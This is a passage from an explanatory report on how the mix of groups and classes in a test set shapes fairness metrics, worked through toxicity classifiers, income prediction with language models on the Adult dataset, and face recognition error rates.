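| Pinned AUC if 75% are toxic | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The model trained without identity comments raises fewer false alarms about gay people but misses more abuse of them. Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that it tends to label unfamiliar comments non-toxic. The model with the better pinned AUC changes with the mix of comments in the test set, a reversal that Borkan and colleagues' own experiment did not produce.

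### Templates and real comments

Templates, like the biographies with swapped names, make it easy to trace a result to a single word. But real comments rarely read like templates, and they can refer to a group without using any listed term, as in "same-sex marriage". Borkan and colleagues therefore asked paid raters which groups each of 450,000 real comments mentioned.

AUCs were lower on the real comments than on the templates, and they differed more between groups. Harmless comments tended to score too high when they mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people, and least often did so when they mentioned men, Christians or Asian people. The groups with the worst results on the templates also had the worst results on the real comments.

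Results from the two kinds of test differed more on how much the newer model had improved. On the templates, the gain for "gay" was large. On real comments of under 100 characters, the newer model was better for most groups, but over comments of all lengths the two versions differed much less. Most of the training data the developers had added consisted of short comments, where the imbalance was worst, and templates are short too. A test using only templates would have overstated the benefit for a typical forum.

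Real comments about gay people may be longer, angrier or more ambiguous than those about Christians, and these differences can cause part of a gap in a classifier's results between the two groups.

### What the AUCs miss once there is a cut-off

All three AUCs depend only on the order of the scores, but a moderator who removes comments automatically has to pick a cut-off. Suppose harmless comments score 0.4 if they mention a group and 0.1 otherwise, while toxic comments score 0.9 if they mention the group and 0.6 otherwise. Every toxic comment outranks every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies every comment correctly. But a cut-off of 0.3 also removes the harmless comments that mention the group, and a cut-off of 0.7 misses the toxic comments that don't.

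Borkan and colleagues propose another metric, the average equality gap, to detect such shifts. For non-toxic comments, it is ½ minus the probability that a random background comment scores higher than a random comment about the group. It is 0 if neither tends to score higher and 0.5 if the group's comments always do. For "gay" it was 0.48 in the older model and 0.47 in the newer one. So a non-toxic template with "gay" still scored higher than a non-toxic one without it about 97% of the time, even though BPSN AUC had risen from 0.57 to 0.84. The shift remained, but it had become small enough to cause fewer mistakes in ranking non-toxic comments against toxic ones.

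Even this gap is an average over cut-offs. Someone who wants to know how many harmless comments a site will remove still has to measure each group's FPR at the site's own cut-off.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, shows that AUC can be a poor guide to error rates. Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written texts with implicit hate, but looked far too lenient there, missing 75% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. It looked too strict on HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts, where it missed 21% of the toxic posts and wrongly flagged 42% of the others.

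### Tests of moderation services and language models

Pinned AUC remained in use after its designers criticized it. *Lost in Moderation* uses it to compare groups and calls it the most reliable option that does not depend on a cut-off. The audit avoids the problem with the weights by including equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts for each group, which gives all four kinds of pair a weight of 25%. It also reports error rates, which reveal failures that would matter at any realistic mix of toxic and non-toxic texts. For example, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

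In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) judge Google's service more favourably. They compared four services on demographic parity, and also compared selection rates among comments that portray a group in a similar light. Google's gaps were the smallest, close to those of a baseline that labels comments at random, and OpenAI's were the largest, especially for sexual orientation. But a service that flags most comments regardless of content will have similar selection rates for every group, and in *Lost in Moderation* Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of harmless real comments. As with the biographies, a perfect classifier would score badly on demographic parity. In the full Jigsaw collection, such a classifier's selection rates for comments about gay people and about heterosexual people would differ by nearly 6 points. Achara and Chhabra add that raising the cut-off from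 0.5 to 0.7 can make a service look either fairer or less fair.

Many researchers now use general-purpose language models to label hateful text. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate) above 0.95. On the full set, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use among themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

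Wang and Song then kept only the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, and compared each group's error with the average for the other six on the same template. The excess FPR for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Matching only the numbers of hateful and non-hateful sentences would not have revealed this drop, because the groups differed in their kinds of non-hateful sentences.

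When the same hateful sentences were compared across groups, Hy4 Preview still missed those about women 8.3 points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In their stated reasons, the models often described hostility to women as personal dislike, but treated the same words about trans people as an attack on a group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4 missed more hate against them when it was added. All four models come from Chinese developers, so the results may not apply to other models.

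Other current tests still use the older metrics. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses the three AUCs to check whether compressing a language model makes it more biased at detecting toxicity, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) uses them for a hate speech classifier. Both combine the groups' values for each AUC with a generalised mean, which gives one number for false alarms and another for missed abuse but doesn't show which group has the problem. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports language models' accuracy for each group, which ranges from 41% to 100%. Differences in the groups' base rates can account for part of such a range.

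### The end of Perspective

Perspective will be available for such tests only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

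They also criticise how researchers interpret its scores. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 17% chance in a forum where 8% of comments are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed.

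Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Where those datasets record which group a text mentions, researchers will still be able to recompute bias metrics for any mix of toxic and non-toxic comments. They will not be able to try new templates or swap the group in an existing sentence, because scoring new text requires a working classifier. OpenAI's free moderation service is one alternative, but its model can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective's did. Researchers can keep open models such as Llama Guard unchanged, but these models take their definition of harmful text from a prompt, so two studies using the same model can measure different things.

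## Predicting income: from small classifiers to language models

Adult, a table of people drawn from a 1994 US census survey, is one of the most popular datasets in research on fair classification. Each row gives 14 facts about a person, such as age, education, marital status and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers have used Adult to study bias metrics, to compare small classifiers and, since 2023, to look for bias in language models. In several of these studies, the mix of people in the test set explains much of the result.

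### The $50,000 cut-off

*Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) reports that 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult earn more than $50,000. A perfect classifier would therefore have a selection-rate gap of −0.19 (women minus men). A classifier that answered "no" for everyone would have no gap in selection rate, TPR or FPR, but its accuracy would be 19 points higher for women (89%) than for men (70%).

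These base rates depend on the income cut-off. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the dataset from census records with exact incomes, which Adult leaves out. It varied the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000, trained new classifiers each time, and compared selection rates and TPRs for Black and white people. The size of the gaps and the effectiveness of methods for reducing them both depended on the cut-off.

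Moving the cut-off changes both the base rates and the people in each class. Someone who earns $40,000 is a low earner when the cut-off is $50,000 and a high earner when it is $30,000. TPR can therefore change too. The classifiers also differed, because each was trained on different labels. The study shows that conclusions drawn from Adult depend on a fairly arbitrary cut-off, but it does not isolate the effect of test-set balance.

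### Every possible result for 56 people

Brzezinski and colleagues studied the class mix without data or a classifier. They generated all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among the eight counts for two groups and calculated six gaps for each. They then looked at how the distribution of each gap changed as the share of positives, or the share of people in one group, went from 1 in 28 to 27 in 28.

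The gaps in accuracy and selection rate could take many different values at every mix, and the chance of a gap of exactly zero stayed almost constant. The gaps in TPR, FPR, precision and negative predictive value (the share of people the classifier labels negative who truly are negative) were less stable. With few positives, for example, a TPR gap of exactly zero became much more likely. The gaps in precision and negative predictive value also became lopsided when one group was larger than the other.

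Small counts explain most of this. If each group has one positive, each TPR is either 0 or 1, and the two match in two of the four possible outcomes. With 14 positives per group, each TPR has 15 possible values, and the two match in only one in 15 outcomes. Accuracy and selection rate are calculated over the whole group, so they can take many values whatever the class mix.

This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for a single classifier's gaps, because it concerns which gaps are possible at each mix. It gives good reason to distrust a TPR gap of zero when the test set has only a few positives. Brzezinski and colleagues note that using just 56 people may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined.

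The calculation also treats every combination as equally likely, so a perfect classifier counts as much as one that labels everyone positive. Swapping true negatives and false positives turns the first classifier into the second. The same swap turns an accuracy gap into a selection-rate gap, which is why the two gaps have identical distributions. Brzezinski and colleagues call the assumption of equal likelihood strong, but argue that it does not depend on any dataset and that classifiers sometimes make mostly wrong predictions for a while after the incoming data change.

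### Six classifiers on subsets of 1,100 people

To check the pattern on real classifiers, Brzezinski and colleagues drew subsets of 1,100 people from Adult. In one series, they varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99% and kept the numbers of women and men equal. In another, they varied the share of women and kept the numbers of high and low earners equal. They trained six common types of classifier, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network, on two thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

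The accuracy and selection-rate gaps were the most stable as the share of high earners changed. The TPR gap became erratic when there were few high earners, and the FPR gap when there were few low earners. The gaps in precision and negative predictive value were the least stable. Changing the share of women made little difference to any metric.

With 1% high earners, a test set of about 363 people contains three or four of them, so each sex's TPR depends on about two people. The selection-rate gap can remain steady even then, because women and men had the same base rate in every subset. If both have a base rate of p, then

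selection-rate gap = p × TPR gap + (1 − p) × FPR gap.

At p = 0.01, the noisy TPR gap has a weight of only 1% in the selection-rate gap. When base rates differ between women and men, the selection-rate gap also reflects that difference, which is 19 points in Adult as collected. The experiment never varied that difference, so the finding that selection rate is a stable metric applies only to data in which women and men are equally likely to be high earners.

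Each classifier also learned from data with the same mix as its test set. A classifier trained on 99% low earners tends to label almost everyone a low earner, which pushes TPR towards zero for both sexes and leaves few positive predictions for calculating precision. Because Brzezinski and colleagues did not test any trained classifier on two different mixes, their results cannot separate the instability caused by training from that caused by testing.

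### How a constant answer can look fair

Kehrenberg and colleagues studied what happens when the labelled training data leave out some groups. They removed either all high-earning women or all women from the labelled training data in Adult. To measure the resulting bias, they needed a test set on which a biased classifier would score badly.

Kehrenberg and colleagues rejected balancing within classes, though it seemed the intuitive choice, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer would then be about as accurate as ordinary classifiers and have no gaps.

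An invented example shows how this happens. A sample contains 1,000 women and 2,000 men, and 11% of the women and 30% of the men are high earners, as in Adult. An ordinary classifier correctly labels 50% of the high-earning women and 65% of the high-earning men, as well as 97% of the low-earning women and 90% of the low-earning men. A second classifier labels everyone a low earner.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, always "no" |
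|---|---|---|
| As collected | 85.6% | 76.3% |
| Balanced within classes, subsampled | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Balanced within classes, oversampled | 82.7% | 70.0% |
| Fully balanced | 75.5% | 50.0% |

Subsampling keeps all 110 high-earning women but only 110 of the 600 high-earning men. High earners fall from 24% of the test set to 11%, so the constant classifier, which always answers "no", is right 89% of the time. It is now only half a point less accurate than the ordinary classifier, and it has no TPR or FPR gap between the sexes. It also does better on worst-group accuracy, the main measure Kehrenberg and colleagues report, with 89% for both sexes against the ordinary classifier's 87% for men.

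On such a test set, a debiasing method that pushed a classifier towards giving everyone the same answer would appear to remove bias with almost no loss in performance. The problem seems to come from making high earners rarer, because with oversampling, which makes them more common, the constant classifier is nearly 13 points behind.

Kehrenberg and colleagues chose full balancing, so a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone gets only 50% accuracy. Averaging the accuracies for the four combinations of sex and income on the original data would give the same result without discarding anyone. The figure for high-earning women would still depend on relatively few people, though.

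### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 200 people

A language model can do the same task if each row of the table is rewritten as a short description. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for 200 people from Adult and asked two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether each person earned more than $50,000. They built three test sets that differed in b, the men's base rate minus the women's.

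In the results below, the selection-rate gap is an absolute value. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the absolute TPR gap and the absolute FPR gap.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 63.5% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 72.5% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, selection-rate gap | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, selection-rate gap | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
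| GPT-3.5, equalized odds difference | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, equalized odds difference | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but less fair on unbalanced data, and that this indicated a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

The selection-rate gaps do not support that conclusion. A perfect classifier selects exactly the high earners, so its gap equals b. That gap would have been 0.50 on the middle test set and 1.00 on the last, making the perfect classifier look less fair than either model.

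At b = 1, the problem is even clearer. Every man in the test set is a high earner and every woman is a low earner, so a model is right whenever it selects a man and wrong whenever it selects a woman. Let m and w be the selection rates for men and women. If the groups are equally large and the model selects men more often, then

accuracy = (m + (1 − w)) / 2, and therefore m − w = 2 × accuracy − 1.

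Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives 0.46 for GPT-3.5 (2 × 0.730 − 1) and 0.71 for GPT-4 (2 × 0.855 − 1), exactly the reported selection-rate gaps. On this test set, the gap depends only on accuracy, so a more accurate model necessarily has a larger gap and looks less fair.

The equalized odds difference is undefined at b = 1. There are no high-earning women and no low-earning men, so women have no TPR, men have no FPR, and neither rate can be compared between the two groups. The reported values of 0.49 and 0.95 may come from software that treats a missing rate as zero. In that case, 0.95 would be the share of men whom GPT-4 labelled high earners.

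### Predicting the results from the balanced test set

Similar arithmetic can show whether the models behaved differently on the three test sets. Suppose that at b = 0 the test set is fully balanced, with 100 women and 100 men and half of each sex high earners. Let a be a model's accuracy on this set and d its selection-rate gap (men minus women). If the model keeps the same TPR and FPR for each sex, then at b = 1:

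- selection-rate gap = d + (2a − 1)
- accuracy = a + d/2

At b = 0.5, with base rates of 75% for men and 25% for women, both figures lie halfway between their values at b = 0 and b = 1.

| | GPT-3.5, predicted / reported | GPT-4, predicted / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap, b = 0.5 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.47 |
| Selection-rate gap, b = 1 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Accuracy, b = 0.5 | 67.8% / 68.5% | 77.8% / 78.5% |
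| Accuracy, b = 1 | 72.0% / 73.0% | 83.0% / 85.5% |

The predictions come close to the reported figures, and chance could easily account for the differences in sets of 200 people. The calculation depends on an assumption about the make-up of the test sets, which neither the paper nor the appendix on the *DecodingTrust* website specifies. If the assumption is right, both models behaved nearly the same way throughout, and the gaps grew because the researchers chose different people for the test sets.

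The predicted increase in the selection-rate gap from b = 0 to b = 1 is 2a − 1. This is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one, so it measures how well the model does the task. GPT-4's gap grew more than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 was better at the task.

The increase in accuracy, however, does depend on bias. It should equal d/2, so a model that selected women and men equally often on the balanced set would gain no accuracy when b rises. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy on the unbalanced sets as a sign of bias towards men, and the arithmetic supports this interpretation.

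### The gaps that remain when base rates are equal

At b = 0, a perfect classifier would have no gap, so these results are better evidence about the models. Wang and colleagues also compared white people with Black people, and people above the average age with those below it.

| At b = 0 | Selection-rate gap, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Equalized odds difference, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.26 |
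| Race | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| Age | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.20 |

GPT-4 may have been somewhat less fair than GPT-3.5, since its figure is larger in all six comparisons. But the evidence is weak, because with 100 people of each sex, a selection-rate gap has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07, more than the 0.04 difference between the two models. The gaps of 0.17 and 0.21 themselves are too large to be easily explained by chance.

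They still do not show that the models relied on sex, although the descriptions stated it. For instance, if low-earning men in the test set worked longer hours than low-earning women, a model could wrongly select more of the men because of their hours.

### Balanced examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested whether solved examples in the prompt could make the models fairer. In one experiment, where the examples had equal base rates for women and men, both models appeared to become much fairer but less accurate. With 16 examples, GPT-4's selection-rate gap fell from 0.71 to 0.38 and its accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%.

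This comparison probably mixes two test sets. The table's caption gives b as 0.5, but the figures without examples are identical to those for b = 1 and fit the identity for that test set exactly. The figures with examples do not fit it. For GPT-4 with 16 examples, 2 × 0.78 − 1 is 0.56, but the reported gap is 0.38. The results Wang and colleagues give elsewhere for b = 0.5 are therefore a more plausible starting point.

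| | No examples, as printed | No examples, b = 0.5 | 16 balanced examples | 32 balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, selection-rate gap | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 73.0% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4, selection-rate gap | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 85.5% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |

From this starting point, 16 examples reduced GPT-4's gap by 0.09 instead of 0.33, and its accuracy by half a point instead of 7.5 points. Even the smaller reduction is not clearly an improvement, because a perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.50 on this test set. GPT-4's equalized odds difference, which is more useful here, fell from 0.40 without examples to 0.27 with 16 and 0.13 with 32.

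Wang and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that kept b at 0 in the test set and varied only the examples. With 32 balanced examples, the selection-rate gap was 0.03 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 without examples. Accuracy was only 2 points lower for GPT-3.5 and half a point lower for GPT-4. When every man in the examples was a high earner and every woman a low earner, the gaps rose to 0.12 and 0.28. The test set's base rates cannot explain these changes, so the examples probably affected how the models treated women and men.

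Accuracy also rose as the examples became less balanced, from 61.5% to 70.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 72.0% to 79.0% for GPT-4. This looks like the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe. However, most of the gain had appeared by the time the examples' base rates differed by 0.5, when the gaps had hardly changed.

### Tests of newer language models

The test mix still affects more recent results, as the comparison of random and balanced census samples by Li and colleagues showed.

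*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the income test for language diffusion models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order rather than from left to right. It kept the sample size of 200 and the equalized odds difference, but its main comparison uses a single "gender-balanced" set of people from Adult and does not vary b.

| Model | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|
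| LLaDA | 12.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 14.0% |
| LLaDA MoE | 12.0% |
| Dream | 33.1% |
| Mercury Edit 2 | 16.0% |

These results come from prompts without misleading text. The figures for the first four models are averages over six orders of filling in the words. Mo and colleagues attribute Dream's higher figure to its tendency to predict that men earn more than $50,000.

Equalized odds difference compares people with the same true income, so greater accuracy does not automatically make a model look less fair, the way it did in *DecodingTrust* at b = 1. Noise is a bigger concern. If a model correctly classifies 60% of high earners and 80% of low earners, regardless of sex, its equalized odds difference would still average about 10% by chance on a fully balanced set of 200 people, with 50 in each combination of sex and income.

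"Gender-balanced" could also mean only that the test set has 100 women and 100 men. With Adult's usual base rates, about 11 of the women would be high earners, and the same unbiased model would score about 15% on average. The figures of 12% to 16% are therefore compatible with no bias. Dream's 33% is harder to explain by chance, especially if the test set was fully balanced.

Mo and colleagues also found that less fair results tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.86, and concluded that accuracy and fairness need not conflict. *DecodingTrust* reached the opposite conclusion, but the two studies varied different things. Mo and colleagues added misleading statements to many of the prompts, including the claim that women earn more than men. A model that follows such a statement will make more mistakes and treat the sexes less equally. In *DecodingTrust*, accuracy and the gaps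 rose together because the difference in base rates grew.

*Disparagement*, an Adult-based test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, has 810 questions in which a language model must choose among three income bands: below $50,000, $50,000 to $70,000, and above $70,000. Adult records only whether someone earned more than $50,000, so its labels do not separate the two higher bands. Researchers can compare how often a model puts women and men in each band, but they cannot use those labels to calculate separate error rates for the two higher bands. The test also measures disparities by education and working hours, which even a perfectly accurate model would show because both are related to pay.

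## Analysing faces: who is in the test set and how gaps are summed up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a test set they had built themselves to evaluate three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. In the spring of 2017, the programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The programs would have looked far more accurate on older public test sets, which had few darker-skinned women.

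### A more balanced set of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks. They rated one photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could rate in Adience.

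Their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the skin scale. Because the populations are near the ends of the scale, a label that is off by one skin type seldom moves a person from "lighter" to "darker". A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The sex labels came from names, titles and appearance.

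| Share of people | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
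| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have missed part of the problem. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the test set are African, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, whose quality is consistent. The programs still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker women, and Microsoft's made no other mistakes on these portraits. But only about 27 of them show lighter-skinned women, so even a true error rate of 10% could easily have produced few or no errors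 in that group. Skin colour itself may not be the cause, since the researchers suggest that it may go along with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

### The same programs with the old mix

The published error rates make it possible to calculate what overall accuracy would have been with the older benchmarks' mix of people. For Microsoft with IJB-A's shares, the overall error is

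0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%,

which is an accuracy of 97.8%.

| Overall accuracy | Pilot Parliaments | Adience's shares | IJB-A's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Face++ | 90.8% | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 93.4% | 94.9% |

The paper gives 90.0% for Face++, but the error rates it reports for the four groups imply 90.8%. The accuracy of IBM's program rises by 7 points even though its classifications stay the same. The real accuracies on IJB-A would probably have been lower than these, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.

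With IJB-A's shares, the gap between women and men also shrinks, from 8.1 to 3.8 points for Microsoft, from 20.6 to 10.3 for Face++ and from 14.7 to 9.3 for IBM. About half of the women in the Pilot Parliaments set have lighter skin, compared with 82% in IJB-A. Balancing only the numbers of women and men would not prevent the gap from shrinking.

Precision gives a different result again. When Face++ labelled a parliamentarian female, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for "male", because it labelled so many women as male. (The paper's table swaps the usual names, calling these figures true positive rates and the share of each group correctly classified "positive predictive value".) With IJB-A's shares, the precision of "male" would be about 96%, because there would be far fewer women to mislabel.

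Researchers can no longer download the original portraits to repeat the test on newer programs, because *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announced that the Algorithmic Justice League would stop distributing them. European privacy law now protects many of the portraits. The League released the three programs' original outputs instead, so researchers can still reweight the 2017 results.

### False matches and false non-matches

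Face verification is a different task. A program compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and a live image of a traveller, and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program declares a match. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false match accepts two different people as one. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the program accepts.
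- A false non-match rejects two photographs of the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the program rejects.

If "same person" is the positive class, FMR is a false positive rate and FNMR is 1 − TPR. A false match can let someone use a stolen passport or, in a police search, lead to the arrest of an innocent person. A false non-match mostly inconveniences a traveller using their own passport.

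The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the largest tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. It found higher false match rates for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), which NIST's Patrick Grother presented in June 2026, still shows large differences between groups. An algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 gave a false match in about 1 in 72 comparisons between different Nigerian women over 65, and in about 1 in 24,000 between different Polish men aged 35 to 50.

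The direction of a gap can depend on the algorithm. Innovatrics' algorithm falsely matches Chinese men aged 20 to 35 several times as often as Polish men of that age (roughly 1 in 3,000 against 1 in 20,000). A December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk shows the opposite pattern, with rates of about 1 in 76,000 for the Chinese men and 1 in 5,800 for the Polish men. The gaps therefore can't be explained just by one group's faces being harder to tell apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks these tests, lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

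False non-match rates differ much less between groups, in relative terms, than false match rates do. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, which covers a 2022 draft report, the worst group's false non-match rate was almost always between one and two times the average (a geometric mean), while the worst group's false match rate was from just over 6 to more than 300 times the average. Poor photographs cause many false non-matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits too low for tall people. False matches occur even with excellent photographs.

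Grother's recent figures for missed matches come from a related task, searching a database of 1.6 million people. When people had entered the database as young teenagers and the search photo was taken ten years later, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. In most other age groups, though, men are easier to recognise than women.

### Differences, ratios and Gini coefficients

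Which error looks more unequal depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Clearview's miss rates differ by 6.8 percentage points, a ratio of only 1.4, while Innovatrics' false match rates for the Nigerian women and the Polish men differ by 1.4 percentage points, a ratio of over 300.

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) used NIST's results for 126 algorithms to compare two ways of combining group gaps in the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) into one number. The fairness discrepancy rate is 1 minus a weighted average of the largest differences between groups in FMR and FNMR. The inequity rate divides the highest group value by the lowest for each error rate, raises each ratio to a power that sets its weight, and multiplies the results.

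Suppose one group has an FMR of 0.001% and an FNMR of 1%, and another has an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 2%. With equal weights, the fairness discrepancy rate is 0.9945, close to the perfect score of 1. The hundredfold difference in false matches accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. The inequity rate is √(100 × 2) = 14.1, and most of it comes from the difference in false matches. Like other ratios, it has no upper limit, and it cannot be calculated if a group has no errors of one type.

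Howard and colleagues proposed a third measure based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For n groups with error rates x₁ to x_n and a mean of x̄,

G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄).

G is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. In the example it is 0.98 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, and their equally weighted average is 0.66.

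NIST now publishes the two errors separately and summarises each in several ways, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the ratios of the highest rate to the arithmetic and geometric means, and a Gini coefficient. An ISO/IEC standard (2024) lists the geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient for comparisons of more than two groups.

These summaries can rank real algorithms differently. Grother's charts give false match rates for 60 groups, one for each combination of six countries, five age bands and two sexes. The summaries below are calculated from those charts, using the Gini coefficient without the n/(n − 1) factor. They will differ from those in NIST's own table, which uses 50 groups based on regions.

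| False match rate | Innovatrics (2023) | CloudWalk (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 in 72 | 1 in 151 |
| Lowest | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Highest / lowest | 331 | 501 |
| Highest / arithmetic mean | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Highest / geometric mean | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Innovatrics' algorithm looks more even than CloudWalk's by the highest-to-lowest ratio, but less even by the other three summaries. That ratio uses only two of the 60 groups, and CloudWalk's is large because its algorithm does exceptionally well on young Chinese men. Removing the ten Chinese groups from the test would reduce CloudWalk's ratio from 501 to 41 and leave Innovatrics' at 331.

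The advantage on the Gini coefficient is small, and a buyer might care more that CloudWalk's worst rate is half that of Innovatrics. Chance may also have inflated all three ratios.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics conflict and tests it on face verification, with groups defined by the initials of people's names. The paper reports strong disagreement (1.10 to 1.14 for one model), although its results table puts the groups in the same order, from best to worst, on accuracy and both error rates. Applying the formula to that table gives 0.91 if high accuracy and high error both count as high ranks, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to error. The reported disagreement may therefore come largely from ranking the metrics in opposite directions.

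### Which people to compare

When a classifier judges one person at a time, random sampling within each class leaves a group's false positive rate unchanged. In verification, each negative example is a pair, so a group's false match rate also depends on whom its members are compared with. NIST compares people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. Innovatrics' algorithm has a false match rate of 1 in 72 when both people are Nigerian women over 65. The rate falls to about 1 in 1,100 when one of them is compared with a Nigerian man over 65, and to 1 in 7,000 or 8,000 when she is compared with a Nigerian woman aged 20 to 35.

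The choice of pairs can even reverse a gap. In another of Grother's charts, which covers men aged 20 to 35, the same algorithm wrongly matches two Polish men in about 42 of every million comparisons and two Ghanaian men in about 646. It wrongly matches a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million. The table shows what would happen if a tester paired each man with others drawn at random from a mixed pool.

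| Men in the pool | False matches per million, Polish men | False matches per million, Ghanaian men | Ratio, Ghanaian to Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country only | 42 | 646 | 15 |
| Half Polish, half Ghanaian | 21 | 323 | 15 |
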